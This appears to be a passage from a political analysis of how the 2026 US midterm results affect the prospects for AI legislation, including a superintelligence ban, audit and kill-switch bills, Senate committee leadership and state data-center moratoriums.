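In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. MeriTalk reported that in an NBC News exit poll, 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

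Every pending bill lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Sanders said he would revive the superintelligence ban in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

A Democratic majority can pass a bill through the House on its own, but not through the rest of the process:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
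|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

These totals assume that every member votes, that the Democratic total in the House stays at 259, and that the 56 includes the independents who sit with the Democrats. Getting four Republican senators to support an audit or kill switch bill seems achievable, since both ideas already have Republican sponsors in the House. It does not seem achievable to get eleven to support a ban on superintelligence, and many Democrats would probably vote against it too.

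Congress could also attach a measure to a bill the President needs, such as the annual defense bill, as it is about to do with the chip restrictions. He would then have to veto the whole bill to stop that measure. Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, but two-thirds of each chamber overrode him.

The most important change for the ban may be in the Senate Commerce Committee. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair, and her published principles for AI legislation include enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Sanders's bill will probably go to the committee, and she is more likely than Cruz to give it a hearing. But her plan would let companies keep developing frontier models, so she has little reason to hold a vote on a ban that would divide her party.

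Other leaders have promised investigations more readily than laws. Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue. House Democrats who will lead committees asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, said in October that he had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction, Lau and colleagues reported. In the Senate, Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen on 1 December. Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, and Schumer has not taken a position on one.

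Support for a pause comes mostly from the party's progressive wing, including Casar and Representative Yassamin Ansari. The new members' positions vary more. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants an independent agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which could require approval before release. Representative-elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado wants independent reviews before major releases. Senator-elect James Talarico of Texas has emphasized export controls and help for displaced workers.

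Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer predicted that in early 2027 Congress would pass a bill regulating frontier models, and that Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America. National Law Review, however, said gridlock could last until after the 2028 elections unless a major AI incident occurred. Hashim's prediction is plausible for a bill requiring audits and incident reports, which overlap with what the companies promised in September. A pause is unlikely to become law by then, since Trump has called companies that build advanced AI "GOLD" and said that only foolish leaders would turn them away.

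Some states could move sooner. Democrats flipped six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and gained full control of six more state governments. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers. If she can impose one, it will affect far more planned construction than Maine's would have, but existing sites in Texas could keep training frontier models.
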